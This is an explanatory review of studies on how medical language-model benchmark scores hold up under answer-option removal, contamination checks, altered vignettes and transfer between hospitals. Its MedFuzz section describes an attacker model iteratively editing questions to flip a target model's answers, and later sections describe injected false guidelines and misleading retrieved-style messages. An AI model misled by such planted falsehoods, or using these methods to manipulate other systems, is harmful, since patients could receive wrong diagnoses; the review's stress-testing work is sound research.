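MediPhi, a small medical model, scored higher on the Polish exam when "none" was the correct answer, apparently because it chose "none" too readily in Polish. On the English version, the same change lowered its score from 63.5% to 20.1%. Including "none" as a wrong answer would have exposed this tendency directly. Without that control, MediPhi looks better at rejecting wrong answers in Polish than Qwen3.5-122B, which scores far higher on every other measure of medical knowledge in the table.

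Lasik and colleagues asked models for only the answer, without written reasoning, which may have made it harder for them to reject the options. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the English medical exam fell from 82.6% to 14.1% when "none" was the correct answer. In the MedQA experiment, where the model could reason step by step, its accuracy fell from 80.9% to 42.7%. The two experiments used different questions and numbers of options, but the smaller drop with reasoning is consistent with the smaller losses of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are reasoning models.

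Even the instructions can change a score greatly. An earlier prompt for the Polish exams included the sample reply "Correct answer is B". A simpler instruction, combined where possible with restricting output to valid answers, raised Meditron3-70B's average on the unchanged questions from 16.8% to 55.8%. Under the earlier prompt, the model had scored 2.6% on the English medical exam. Choosing the same letter every time would normally score about 20%, so the scoring program probably could not read most of the model's replies.

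### The same questions without options

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models on 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets (a set of practice questions for American exams), with and without the answer options. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not one of the twelve models, judged whether each free-text answer matched the official one. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them, and every model lost at least 23 percentage points.

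The table shows six models' scores on MedQA. The last column gives the average number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per question, calculated from the totals for each format.

| Model | With options | Without options | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% | 76.5% | 1,620 → 490 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7% | 70.2% | 2,620 → 1,950 |
| MedGemma 27B | 92.0% | 56.1% | 1,620 → 180 |
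| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.9% | 55.2% | 5,730 → 530 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.3% | 62.0% | 1,890 → 900 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 35.1% | 1,690 → 390 |

Removing the answer options changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. A hospital choosing between two small models by MedQA score would pick Qwen 3.5 9B over GPT-OSS 20B, but GPT-OSS 20B does better when it has to produce the answer itself.

Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of the multiple-choice score measures the ability to eliminate implausible options or recognise the right one. The fall in scores has at least three other possible causes.

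Some questions make no sense without their options. One MedMCQA item reads "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", and many true statements would complete it. The researchers kept such items in the set of 2,576 questions. MedMCQA, which mostly asks for single facts, had the largest drop (36 points), compared with 29 for MedQA and 28 for MedBullets. Such items may explain the larger drop, though other features of the questions could too.

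Lasik and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by converting only questions that seemed answerable without the answer options. Medical experts still marked the question as invalid in 167 of 1,200 annotations. The best model averaged 63% on these open questions, so even questions chosen for this format remained difficult.

Strict grading could also lower the free-text scores. When a question allows two readings, a model may give a sound answer that differs from the official one. Lasik and colleagues examined 71 answers on which one human expert disagreed with seven AI judges, and found that 20 answered a valid alternative reading. The experts had accepted 19 of these 20, while the AI judges usually rejected such answers. Thirteen of the 20 came from an annotator whom the researchers had treated as an outlier and excluded from their main results, so the total may overstate how common the problem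 is.

The AI judge in the Polish study was more lenient overall than the experts, accepting 270 of 743 answers while the experts accepted 220. AI judges tended to overlook invented medical terms and errors in unnecessary explanations. An AI judge can therefore be too strict about alternative readings and still give models a higher total score than doctors would.

In the MedQA experiment, a veterinarian reviewed 50 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 49, including all 25 rejections. With no errors found in 25 cases, the true share of wrong rejections could still be as high as about 11%, which would account for only about 5 or 6 points of the 31-point fall. Strict grading is therefore unlikely to explain most of the result, though this estimate depends on one reviewer, who was not a physician and who saw the judge's verdicts and reasons.

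The third possible cause is that the models did less reasoning when the options were removed. They used hundreds or thousands fewer tokens per question, which is too large a difference to explain by the removal of a few short options from the prompt. Qwen 3.5 9B and the two MedGemma models used about 90% fewer tokens and had the three largest drops in accuracy, at 37 to 40 points. The other nine models used 25% to 77% fewer tokens and lost 24 to 33 points.

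Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models more dependent on options, because the two MedGemma models had the largest drops. But shorter reasoning could also explain this result. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest drop despite using 70% fewer tokens, so the amount of text doesn't fully explain the drops. Running both formats with similar amounts of reasoning would help to separate the effect of medical training from that of shorter reasoning.

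People would probably lose some accuracy without options too, since recognising an answer is generally easier than recalling it. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) cites studies that compared the two formats on pathology board exams and with pharmacy students. Nananukul and Kejriwal had no human test-takers, so their results cannot show whether the models depend on options more than doctors do. A buyer may care less about that comparison than about the absolute score. If a system has to suggest a diagnosis without a list, 76.5% is a better guide to GPT-5.6 Luna's ability than 94.7%, although ambiguous questions and shorter reasoning may make 76.5% an underestimate.

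### Reconstructing the question from its options

MedQA has been public for years, so models may have been trained on its questions and answers. To look for signs of this, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to write the missing question. Like the hypothesis-only tests on inference items, this test withholds the input a model should need. The judge accepted a reconstruction if it asked for the same thing as the original question.

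Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B 9.3%. Models were also more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 points with the answer options and 14.5 points without them, which could be a sign of contamination.

The researchers' own checks suggest instead that the models inferred the questions from the answer options. Another AI model reviewed 120 accepted reconstructions twice, and both runs classified 107 of them as ones that could have come from the options and standard textbook associations. For example, if the options are four kinds of hernia, a model can guess that the question describes a hernia and asks which kind it is. Neither run found a reconstruction that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original question. This evidence is limited because the prompt told the models reconstructing the questions not to invent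 patient details, which may have discouraged them from including any they remembered.

The link between reconstruction and accuracy also disappeared when the researchers compared different models on the same question. The odds of a correct answer were 1.07 times as high for models that had reconstructed the question as for those that had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). Some questions are probably easier both to answer and to reconstruct.

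Most of the models' correct answers, including about 72% of Qwen 3.7 Plus's, were to questions that the models could not reconstruct. This is some evidence against memorisation but does not rule it out, because a model could fail to write a question from its four answer options and still recognise it when shown the full text.

In a further check, the models had to complete the text of 180 questions from the first half of each. Some prompts named the benchmark, which might have helped a model that had memorised it. Near-verbatim completions were rare, with 10 in 2,160 attempts when the prompt named the benchmark and 4 in 2,160 when it did not. None of the checks found clear evidence of contamination, but this result does not rule it out, because a model can memorise an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

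New editions of the Polish exams appear every year, so Lasik and colleagues could compare contamination across editions. They gave models a quiz that required picking out the original wording of an exam question from among several altered versions. Estimated contamination was similar for the 2015, 2020 and 2026 editions. For Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024, the estimate was about 18% for 2015 and between 13.5% and 18% for 2026. The model could not have trained on the 2026 edition, so much of these estimates probably reflects errors in the method or questions repeated from earlier years.

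An exam question can appear online without its answer. A web search for one 2023 edition of the medical exam returned 194 pages, of which an AI model judged 169 to contain the question but only 36 to contain the correct answer. Many of the pages without the correct answer were paid revision sites that hide the answers. The models' scores on the English versions of the medical and dental exams also showed no consistent fall in recent editions. Scores should have fallen if the models had relied mainly on remembering old questions.

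## Medical exam questions with the case description altered

A medical exam question usually opens with a vignette, a short description of a patient's history, symptoms and test results. Real descriptions include irrelevant facts and mistaken beliefs and leave out tests, and patients word them differently than examiners do. Researchers have therefore altered vignettes in ways that should leave the right answer unchanged, to see whether a model's answer changes.

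These experiments measure three different things, which people often confuse. Suppose each question has 1,000 versions with the same correct answer, and a model gets 990 of them right. A program that searches all the versions will find a failure for every question, so the model scores 0% under search. Its accuracy on randomly chosen versions is 99%. Given two random versions of the same question, it gets exactly one right about 2% of the time.

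Let *q_i* be the share of acceptable versions of question *i* that the model answers correctly. The score under a complete search is the share of questions with *q_i* = 1, the average accuracy is the mean of *q_i*, and the disagreement rate is the mean of 2*q_i*(1 − *q_i*). Only the average accuracy can be used to estimate an error rate in use, and only if each kind of version is as common in the test as in practice.

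### A search for details that change the answer

*MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method in which testers feed a program unexpected inputs until it fails. The researchers started from 1,181 American MedQA questions. The guidelines for writing such questions forbid using a patient's race, income or habits in a way that encourages stereotyped reasoning. Doctors see these details in real patients, so the researchers had a model add them to the questions.

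One model, the attacker, edits the question, and another, the target, answers it. GPT-4 was always the attacker, even when a separate copy of GPT-4 was the target. The loop works as follows:

1. The target answers the original question. If it is wrong, the loop ends.
2. The attacker receives the question, the correct answer, the target's reasoning and the target's confidence in each option on a scale of 1 to 5. It writes a plan and then an edited question.
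3. The target answers the edited question in a new session, with no record of earlier versions.
4. If the answer is still right, the attacker receives the new reasoning and confidence scores, analyses why the edit failed and writes another.
5. The loop stops at the first wrong answer or after five attempts.

In the main published example, a six-year-old African American boy has jaundice, anaemia and severe bone pain, and his blood contains elongated, curved cells. GPT-3.5 correctly chose sickle cell disease. The attacker then added that the boy's family was poor, that his parents used herbal remedies and came from a region where haemoglobin C was more common, that he often visited hospital for minor ailments, and that a sibling had alpha-thalassaemia. GPT-3.5 changed its answer to haemoglobin C, a different inherited variant.

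The curved cells still point to sickle cell disease, so the new answer is wrong. But the edit broke the attacker's instructions, which forbade adding medical or statistical evidence for a wrong option. Ness and colleagues acknowledge that the family and regional history make the other genetic conditions more likely. The example therefore mixes stereotypes with weak but legitimate evidence.

### Accuracy after each round

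Each further attempt lowered accuracy by less than the one before. After five attempts, the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were still comparable to the human average of 76.6% on the licensing exams. That comparison favours the humans, who took the unedited exam.

The curve can only go down, because the loop stops at the first wrong answer. Chance alone would lower it, since Ness and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, which makes answers vary from run to run. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time will give at least one wrong answer in five attempts 23% of the time, even if the edits have no effect. The researchers repeated the whole loop five times and averaged the results, which makes the result more precise, but each loop still allows up to five chances to fail.

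When a search finds an edit that changes a model's answer, the effect on the model's error rate depends on how often similar texts occur. Poverty and herbal remedies are common in patients' histories, but the details added in MedFuzz were chosen using the model's reasoning, so they are not a random sample of those histories. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites MedFuzz as evidence that minor rewording can change GPT-4's answers even without adversarial intent, although MedFuzz's edits were substantial and deliberately adversarial.

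### Whether an edit would fool a physician

The attacker's prompt instructs it to keep the right answer unchanged and obvious to a knowledgeable clinician. For the case studies, GPT-4 ranked the successful edits from one run, and the paper's medical co-authors reviewed the top ten and selected four. They looked for cases where the right answer still held and the model seemed misled rather than given a harder question. No independent doctors answered the edited questions, so nobody knows what share of the successful edits across the benchmark would pass such a review.

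The researchers also tested whether each of the four flips could be due to chance. For each case they had GPT-4 write 30 control edits with the same sentence structure and number of words but different content. Let *p̂*₀ be the estimated probability of a correct answer to the original question, *p̂*ₐ the probability after the successful edit, and *p̂*ᵢ the probability after control edit *i*. The p-value is the share of control edits that shift the probability at least as much as the successful one:

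p = (number of controls with |*p̂*ᵢ − *p̂*₀| ≥ |*p̂*ₐ − *p̂*₀|) / 30.

None of the 30 control edits for the sickle cell case had as large an effect, so the p-value for that case is below 1/30. The other three cases had p-values of 0.1 or more. The sickle cell result is only moderate evidence, because testing four cases calls for a stricter threshold of about 0.0125, and 30 controls are too few to reach it.

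The controls also can't separate the effect of stereotypes from the effect of evidence. One control changed the parents from "immigrants from a region where HbC is more prevalent" to researchers in a region with more malaria, and replaced their herbal remedies with modern treatments. This removed both the genetic clue and the stereotype, so the loss of either could have changed the model's answer.

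The target model's explanations were a poor guide to why its answers changed. In 10–20% of the successful attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the explanation omitted all of the added details, and in most it omitted at least one. Some of these answers may have changed by chance rather than because of the added details. Still, a doctor reading the explanation would often not have known that an added detail might have affected the answer.

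### Irrelevant sentences built from the wrong options

When researchers use a fixed set of edits instead of searching for effective ones, they avoid the bias of selecting only edits that worked. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models*, tested 28 models on 2,904 text-only practice questions for the American neurosurgery board exam. For each question, GPT-4o picked a medical term from a wrong option and wrote a sentence using it in a non-medical sense. If a wrong option mentioned cancer, for instance, the sentence added to the question might be "The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer."

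Every model lost accuracy, with losses of 1.4% to 6.7% for the six proprietary models and 5.6% to 20.4% for the 19 general-purpose open models. Six models passed the original exam, and one of them failed the version with the added sentences. Models with higher original scores tended to lose less (a rank correlation of −0.66).

These are average losses, so they are a better guide to error rates than the results of a search, but they apply only when every question contains such a sentence. If one clinical note in ten contained one and the model lost five percentage points on those notes, its overall accuracy would fall by half a point. Notes also contain other noise, such as copied paragraphs and transcription errors, which could lower accuracy by more or less.

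Each of the sentences repeats a term from a wrong option, so they are not random noise. Vishwanath and colleagues did not compare them with equally odd sentences that lacked such a term, so the result can't show whether the term or any stray remark lowered the scores. No neurosurgeons answered the altered questions either. A board candidate would probably ignore a zodiac sign, but some terms may have been harder to use in a plainly irrelevant sentence.

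### Questions that punish the habitual answer

Researchers can also write questions from scratch so that a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 such questions for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. They based the questions on the Einstellung effect, in which people stick to a method that has worked before and miss a better one.

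The questions use three devices. Some contain a fact that rules out the usual conclusion. In one, a patient takes blood thinners, which would normally raise the possibility of a brain bleed, but the patient has no brain. Others make an immediate treatment tempting when the right choice is to seek more information, and 53 of the 100 questions included that option. The rest place a laboratory value near a standard cutoff but describe a patient to whom the cutoff doesn't apply.

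This study also gave the same questions to doctors, which the two previous studies did not. Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. When asked how to measure blood pressure in a patient with an amputated limb, o1 recommended using the forehead and referred to special cuffs that do not exist.

The comparison makes it unlikely that general difficulty explains the whole gap, but five doctors are a small sample. The study gives a standard error of 5.3 points for their average score. If this reflects the variation among the five, the 95% interval for the average runs from about 51% to 81%, which includes DeepSeek-R1's score.

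Most of the doctors were wrong on 20 items, which raises the possibility that those questions were flawed. Over 15 runs, DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on nine of them and reliably wrong on eight. Kim and colleagues argue that ambiguous or mislabelled questions would have made the model's answers inconsistent. That is reasonable for ambiguous questions, but a wrong answer key would make both doctors and models look confidently wrong. The researchers did inspect the eight questions and found no systematic fault.

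It is unclear how many of the models' errors came from habit. Testing the models on a matched version of each question without the twist would help show this. If a model answered the ordinary version correctly and then gave the same answer when the twist made it wrong, habit would be the likely cause. As with "none of the above", a model's general reluctance to choose "seek more information" could also lower its score.

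A 48% error rate on these questions does not predict the same error rate on patients, and Kim and colleagues say that such questions are unlikely to arise in practice. However, the doctors' scores suggest that the weakness is greater in those models than in people.

### Wording, format and tone as patients vary them

In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary variation in how people ask questions, rather than deliberate attempts to make a model fail. In a first experiment, GPT-4.1-mini answered 949 MedQA questions without seeing the options, and another model judged 59.9% of its answers correct. The researchers then changed one feature of the prompt at a time. The two middle columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracy and the share of questions whose result changed.

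| Change to the prompt | Result changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence expressing urgency and anxiety | 13.6% | about 7% | about 6% | 58.7% |
| Case rewritten in the first person | 15.2% | about 8% | about 7% | 59.6% |
| Test results and vital signs removed | 14.6% | about 12% | about 3% | 51.3% |
| Symptom history removed | 27.3% | about 25% | about 3% | 38.0% |
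| User disagrees with the model's first answer | 31.6% | about 21% | about 10% | 49.2% |
| Answer options shown | 28.3% | about 3% | about 25% | 82.1% |

Only the two changes of tone keep the clinical content intact. They changed the results of about one question in seven, but average accuracy barely moved because gains and losses almost cancelled out. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would miss this instability, but treating 15.2% as the added error rate would overstate the harm about fiftyfold.

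Some of these reversals would have occurred without any change in tone, because the researchers used a temperature of 0.7. The published rates have no baseline for asking the identical question twice. A model that is right half the time on 28% of questions and always gives the same answer on the rest would show a 14% reversal rate between identical runs. The tone results could therefore reflect anything from a real effect of tone to almost pure sampling noise.

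In the main experiment, Li and colleagues used 2,697 questions that patients had sent to an online medical service. Nearly all (99.6%) were in the first person, unlike exam vignettes. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, listed possible diagnoses for each question and then for a neutral third-person version of it, which left out emotion, irrelevant details and the patient's own guesses.

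The neutral wording produced shorter lists, and a larger share of the diagnoses on them were plausible. But the lists included fewer of the most likely diagnoses and fewer of the dangerous ones that a doctor should rule out, partly because a shorter list has room for fewer diagnoses. Whether the shorter lists are better depends on the user. A specialist may prefer them, while a triage service can't risk omitting a heart attack.

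Three other language models had compiled the reference diagnoses by majority vote. Two clinicians checked 50 questions and agreed that, for ten of them, the list of dangerous conditions lacked at least one diagnosis. A model could therefore name a condition that doctors consider important and receive no credit for it.

### Counterfactuals written by the model

The tests so far measure whether an answer stays the same when it should. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, also tested the reverse by asking six models to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different option correct. One question asks for the starting dose of heparin for a patient weighing 50 kg. Doubling the weight to 100 kg doubles the dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units, so this change succeeds.

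Each model attempted this task on 150 MedQA questions, and 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. In 385 of the failures, the model made a change but gave its original answer to the altered case. For example, one model changed a patient with bowel disease from a man to a woman. In another 175, the model changed too much. Some models with similar exam accuracy had very different success rates. MedGemma 27B scored 87.1% on the exam questions and 63.3% on this task, while a DeepSeek model scored 81.6% and 10.0%.

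The researchers call this weakness counterfactual fragility, but the task may be harder than it sounds. The model had to edit the case so that the first wrong option on the list became correct, whether or not a small change could do that. No doctors attempted the task, and language models judged whether the changes were plausible. A low score shows that a model is poor at making these edits, but doesn't show that its original answer relied on a shortcut.

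In a second experiment, Purkayastha and colleagues placed a description of the patient's race and sex before each case. They report that 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) differed from the answer given without the description. However, the six models' individual rates range from 16.0% to 59.3% and average 36%. Since every model contributed the same number of comparisons, this average should equal the overall rate, and the researchers do not explain why it doesn't.

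The edits were also defective. One altered case begins "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman", so it is unclear who the patient is. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, and the researchers ran questions ten times but do not report how often the answers differed between runs. The result therefore cannot show how much race or sex affected the answers.

Even a clean test of this kind would say little about the error rate. If two versions of a question have the same right answer, two different replies cannot both be correct. The error rates on the two versions, *e*₁ and *e*₂, must therefore satisfy

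*e*₁ + *e*₂ ≥ *d*,

where *d* is the share of questions on which the answers differ. A disagreement rate of 20% implies an average error rate of at least 10%, which is less than the error rate that most of these models already had on the exam. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version has a disagreement rate of zero.

### Tests on newer models

The models in MedFuzz, the neurosurgery study and the study of inflexible reasoning mostly date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are out of date. None of the 2026 studies above repeats those three tests on current models. The closest evidence comes from tests that add false medical claims, which interfere much more strongly than a zodiac sign does.

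*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 configurations of models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10,932 questions. Adding one false statement that supported a wrong option, such as an invented guideline, lowered mean accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. Models with higher accuracy on the original questions did not always resist the false statements better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to high reasoning effort, fell from 83.5% to 29.9%. GPT-5.4, set to medium effort, started at 81.3% but changed only 36.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 65.0% for Gemini.

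This loss is an average, because the researchers did not search for the statement that worked best against each model. It applies only where someone has supplied a convincing falsehood. Clinicians who reviewed a sample judged that the original answer was still right in 84.3% of cases, so faulty items could explain part of the loss but not most of it. Doctors did not answer the altered questions, and some might also trust an official-looking guideline.

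In another version, the prompt contained a true statement for the right option and a false one for each wrong option. As in Green Shielding, mean accuracy was almost unchanged (70.5%) but many individual answers were reversed, with the models changing 18.7% of their originally correct answers to wrong ones.

False claims can also appear later in a conversation. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (Manczak, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 25.5% when a follow-up message presented misleading material in the style of retrieved documents.

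Some of the older tests would be easy to repeat. Kim and colleagues published their 100 questions, although newer models may have trained on them since. The neurosurgery questions are proprietary, so Vishwanath and colleagues did not release their altered versions. Anyone who wants to test a current model on them needs permission to use the question bank.

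## Clinical notes from another hospital

The clinical notes given to a model differ from those it was trained on whenever a hospital adopts a model built elsewhere or keeps one in use for long enough. Nobody plans these changes, unlike the researchers' changes to the exam questions. Two lines of research have measured the resulting drop in performance on real notes. One tests models that extract facts from patients' social histories, and the other tests models that predict which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital.

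### What differs between hospitals

*Structured Semantics from Unstructured Notes* (2025) lists institutional culture, billing practices and clinicians' individual styles among the things that shape a note. Hospitals have their own templates and abbreviations. Some clinicians copy paragraphs from one day's note into the next, so a problem can stay in the text after the patient has recovered. *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* reports that notes at the Inselspital in Bern often group a stroke patient's other conditions in a section on risk factors instead of listing each as a diagnosis.

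Patients also differ, and so do the habits of the staff who code diagnoses and treatments. In *FoMoH* (2025), which used coded records rather than text, patients averaged 118.4 distinct events a year at Columbia University's medical centre and 28.6 at Stanford's. A model pretrained at Stanford did consistently worse at Columbia than the same kind of model pretrained at Columbia.

If *x* is a note and *y* its label, their joint distribution can be split in two ways:

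P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) · P(*x* | *y*).

A change in the inputs alters P(*x*) but not P(*y* | *x*). For example, clinicians at the University of Washington sometimes write "nicotine" where those at other hospitals write "tobacco". Any doctor would understand "nicotine" here, but a model trained on the other hospitals' notes might not.

When only the frequency of an outcome changes, P(*y*) changes but P(*x* | *y*), the distribution of notes for a given outcome, stays the same. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, give a 30-day readmission rate of 6% for MIMIC-III, the critical-care database, and 11.17% for a trial at NYU Langone Health in New York. Suppose a phrase is four times as common in the notes of patients who return as in those of other patients. A patient whose notes contain it then has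 a 20% risk of readmission at the lower rate and a 33% risk at the higher one. A model trained at one rate and used at the other would give the wrong probabilities but rank patients just as well, so its AUROC would not change.

The relation between notes and outcomes, P(*y* | *x*), can also change. Suppose a hospital starts sending a nurse to visit every heart-failure patient in the week after discharge. The discharge notes read as before, but the same note now implies a lower risk of readmission. Moving a model from one hospital to another usually involves all of these changes.

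### Social histories from Boston and Seattle

In 2022, fifteen teams took part in a competition to extract facts about alcohol, drugs, tobacco, work and housing from SHAC, the corpus behind the drug-use experiments. Lybarger, Yetisgen and Uzuner (2023), in *The 2022 n2c2/UW Shared Task on Extracting Social Determinants of Health*, report the results. The notes came from a Boston hospital (the MIMIC-III part) and from the University of Washington's hospitals in Seattle. The main score was

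F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where precision *P* is the share of extracted facts that are correct and recall *R* is the share of recorded facts that the system finds. A Microsoft system based on the language model T5 had the best F1 in all three tests.

| Training notes | Test notes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 0.909 | 0.893 | 0.901 |
| Boston | Seattle | 0.811 | 0.740 | 0.774 |
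| Boston and Seattle | Seattle | 0.891 | 0.887 | 0.889 |

The fall from 0.901 to 0.774 overstates the effect of changing hospitals. Most of the Seattle notes in that test came from a set in which an algorithm had picked 79% of the notes for being varied and hard to classify. This selection also led to more drug use, homelessness and unemployment in the notes. The other two tests used randomly chosen notes. On the 259 randomly chosen Seattle notes, the leading teams' F1 was only 0.04 lower than in Boston for finding a mention, and 0.07 lower for details such as its status. The gain from adding Seattle notes to the training data is overstated for the same reason, although adding them did bring performance close to the Boston level.

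Lybarger and colleagues also read notes that the leading systems did badly on. Many Seattle notes contained a blank template ("Tobacco use: _ Alcohol: _ Drug Use: _"), and the systems extracted substance use from the headings alone. This looks like a shortcut in which the name of a substance is enough for the systems to extract its use.

Other errors look more like gaps in knowledge. The systems missed "nicotine" and "toxic habits", and they failed to connect "undomiciled" or the name of a local shelter with homelessness, for which the Boston notes usually used the word "homeless". A clinician newly arrived from Boston might not know that Union Gospel Mission is a shelter either. Others came from the labelling rules. The systems created housing entries for "Lives in a private residence", but the rules required enough information to tell whether the patient was homeless or lived alone, with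 family or with others.

Housing had the largest losses, at 0.14 for finding a mention and 0.17 for its labelled details. *Large language models to identify social determinants of health* also found a large loss for housing. Its fine-tuned Flan-T5 model had a macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, of 0.70 on new patients from the same hospital system and 0.57 on MIMIC-III. The F1 for housing fell from 0.55 to zero, which accounts for about 60% of the drop in macro-F1. If few of the MIMIC-III notes mentioned housing problems, a handful of errors could have caused that zero.

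### Readmission prediction at NYU Langone

Predicting readmission is harder than extracting an answer that is already in the text, because readmission depends partly on what happens after the patient goes home. Jiang and colleagues built a model for this task called NYUTron, which has the same design as BERT and 109 million parameters. They trained it on 7.25 million notes from NYU Langone's four hospitals, then fine-tuned it to predict from a discharge note whether the patient would return within 30 days.

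NYUTron's AUROC was 0.841 on notes drawn at random from the same period as the training notes, 0.802 on notes from the following months, and 0.787 in a trial on 29,286 discharges in early 2022. This is a drop of about 0.05 within the same health system. In the trial, the model identified 82% of the patients who were readmitted, but only 21% of the patients it flagged were readmitted. These figures imply that it flagged about 13,000 patients, or 45% of all discharges.

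Jiang and colleagues then compared the Manhattan and Brooklyn hospitals. At each, a model fine-tuned on local notes did better than one fine-tuned on the other hospital's notes, whichever hospital's notes the models were pretrained on. This was true in Brooklyn even though the Manhattan dataset was 2.6 times as large, so more data from elsewhere did not make up for the lack of local data.

The layout of the notes could explain part of the difference. NYUTron processes only the first 512 tokens of a note. Discharge notes average about 860 words in Manhattan and 1,260 in Brooklyn, so that covers at most 60% of an average-length note in Manhattan and 41% in Brooklyn. If one hospital puts the medication list first and another puts the discharge plan first, the model receives different information about similar patients.

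### The hospitals and patients with the worst results

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, started from the same pretrained model but used admission notes, which are available earlier. They fine-tuned one version on notes from all four hospitals and a separate version on each hospital's notes alone, then tested them on new patients from the second half of 2021. The table gives the AUROC for each.

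| Hospital | Local notes for fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on all four | Fine-tuned locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.740 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.572 |

Every hospital had contributed to the combined model, so this was not an external validation, and the model might do worse at a new one. Even so, its performance at Hospital 4 was close to guessing. Rahman and colleagues report an 11.74% gain from local fine-tuning there, but that is a relative gain, equal to six points in absolute terms, and performance remained poor.

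The gain may also be partly due to chance. If Hospital 4 supplied the same share of the later notes as of the training notes, its test set had about 440 notes and 60 readmissions. The 95% interval around 0.512 would then be about 0.43 to 0.59, which includes the local model's score. The evidence for better calibration is more consistent, since the average gap between predicted risk and actual readmission rate fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at Hospital 4 and from 0.27 to 0.08 at Hospital 3.

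A shortage of training notes does not fully explain Hospital 4's result. The combined model had an AUROC of 0.709 on Hospital 4 notes drawn at random from the training period, so most of the drop in performance appeared only with later patients. Those patients' notes were not unusually worded, since the pretrained model predicted them about as well as the later notes from the other hospitals. A different readmission rate would not by itself change the AUROC. The random test may have been easier because the model had already been trained on other notes about some of the same patients, but that overlap should have made the test easier at Hospital 3 too, where the AUROC fell by only about one point. A change in Hospital 4's patients or care is therefore a plausible cause, though the study did not identify one.

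Rahman and colleagues also tried adding training notes that resembled those of the two small hospitals. In the random test, the extra notes raised the AUROC from 0.712 to 0.751 at Hospital 3 and from 0.709 to 0.748 at Hospital 4. On later patients, doing so lowered the AUROC to 0.679 at Hospital 3 and 0.500 at Hospital 4. A developer who relied on the random test would have adopted a method that made the model worse in use.

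Predictions were also worse for older and sicker patients. The combined model's AUROC was 0.648 for patients over 60 and 0.808 for those aged 18 to 35. It was 0.581 for the most severely ill and 0.748 for those with the fewest other illnesses. It was 0.652 for patients with government insurance, which includes the Medicare programme for people over 65, and 0.764 for those with private insurance.

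About half of the fine-tuning notes were about patients over 60, so a lack of data cannot explain the result for this group. These patients may be harder to tell apart. Noticing that a patient is old and ill helps to rank that patient against a healthy 25-year-old, but not against other old, ill patients.

The model's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for predicting readmission was 2.6 times that of random ranking among the least ill patients and 1.3 times among the sickest. Random ranking gives an AUPRC about equal to the readmission rate, which was 0.09 for the least ill and 0.33 for the sickest. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the model was comparatively better at finding true readmissions among the sickest patients, because its AUPRC was 0.43 for them and 0.24 for the least ill, but that comparison doesn't account for the difference in readmission rates.

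### Prompted models at more than one site

There is little direct evidence on whether models that work from a prompt transfer better to another hospital than models trained on local notes. They might, because they have not been trained on one hospital's notes and so could not have learned their peculiarities. *Realizing the potential of social determinants data in EHR systems*, a review of the field, observes that many extraction studies use a single site and never assess whether their methods work elsewhere.

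Prompted models have become more accurate. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that small models trained on clinical text did substantially better than prompted ones. *ClinicRealm* (2024), which included later models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, found the reverse for predicting death and readmission from notes. Neither finding shows how much accuracy a prompted model loses on notes from another hospital.

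Most studies that do compare sites trained the models first. The Bern researchers fine-tuned Mistral-24B, a model from 2025, on their own notes. When they ran it unchanged on 250 American discharge summaries, its macro-F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.88. Keloth, Selek and Chen (2025), in *Social Determinants of Health Extraction From Clinical Notes Across Institutions*, trained language models to follow extraction instructions. The best model identified social factors with an F1 above 0.9 within a dataset, but the researchers found obstacles when they moved models between datasets.

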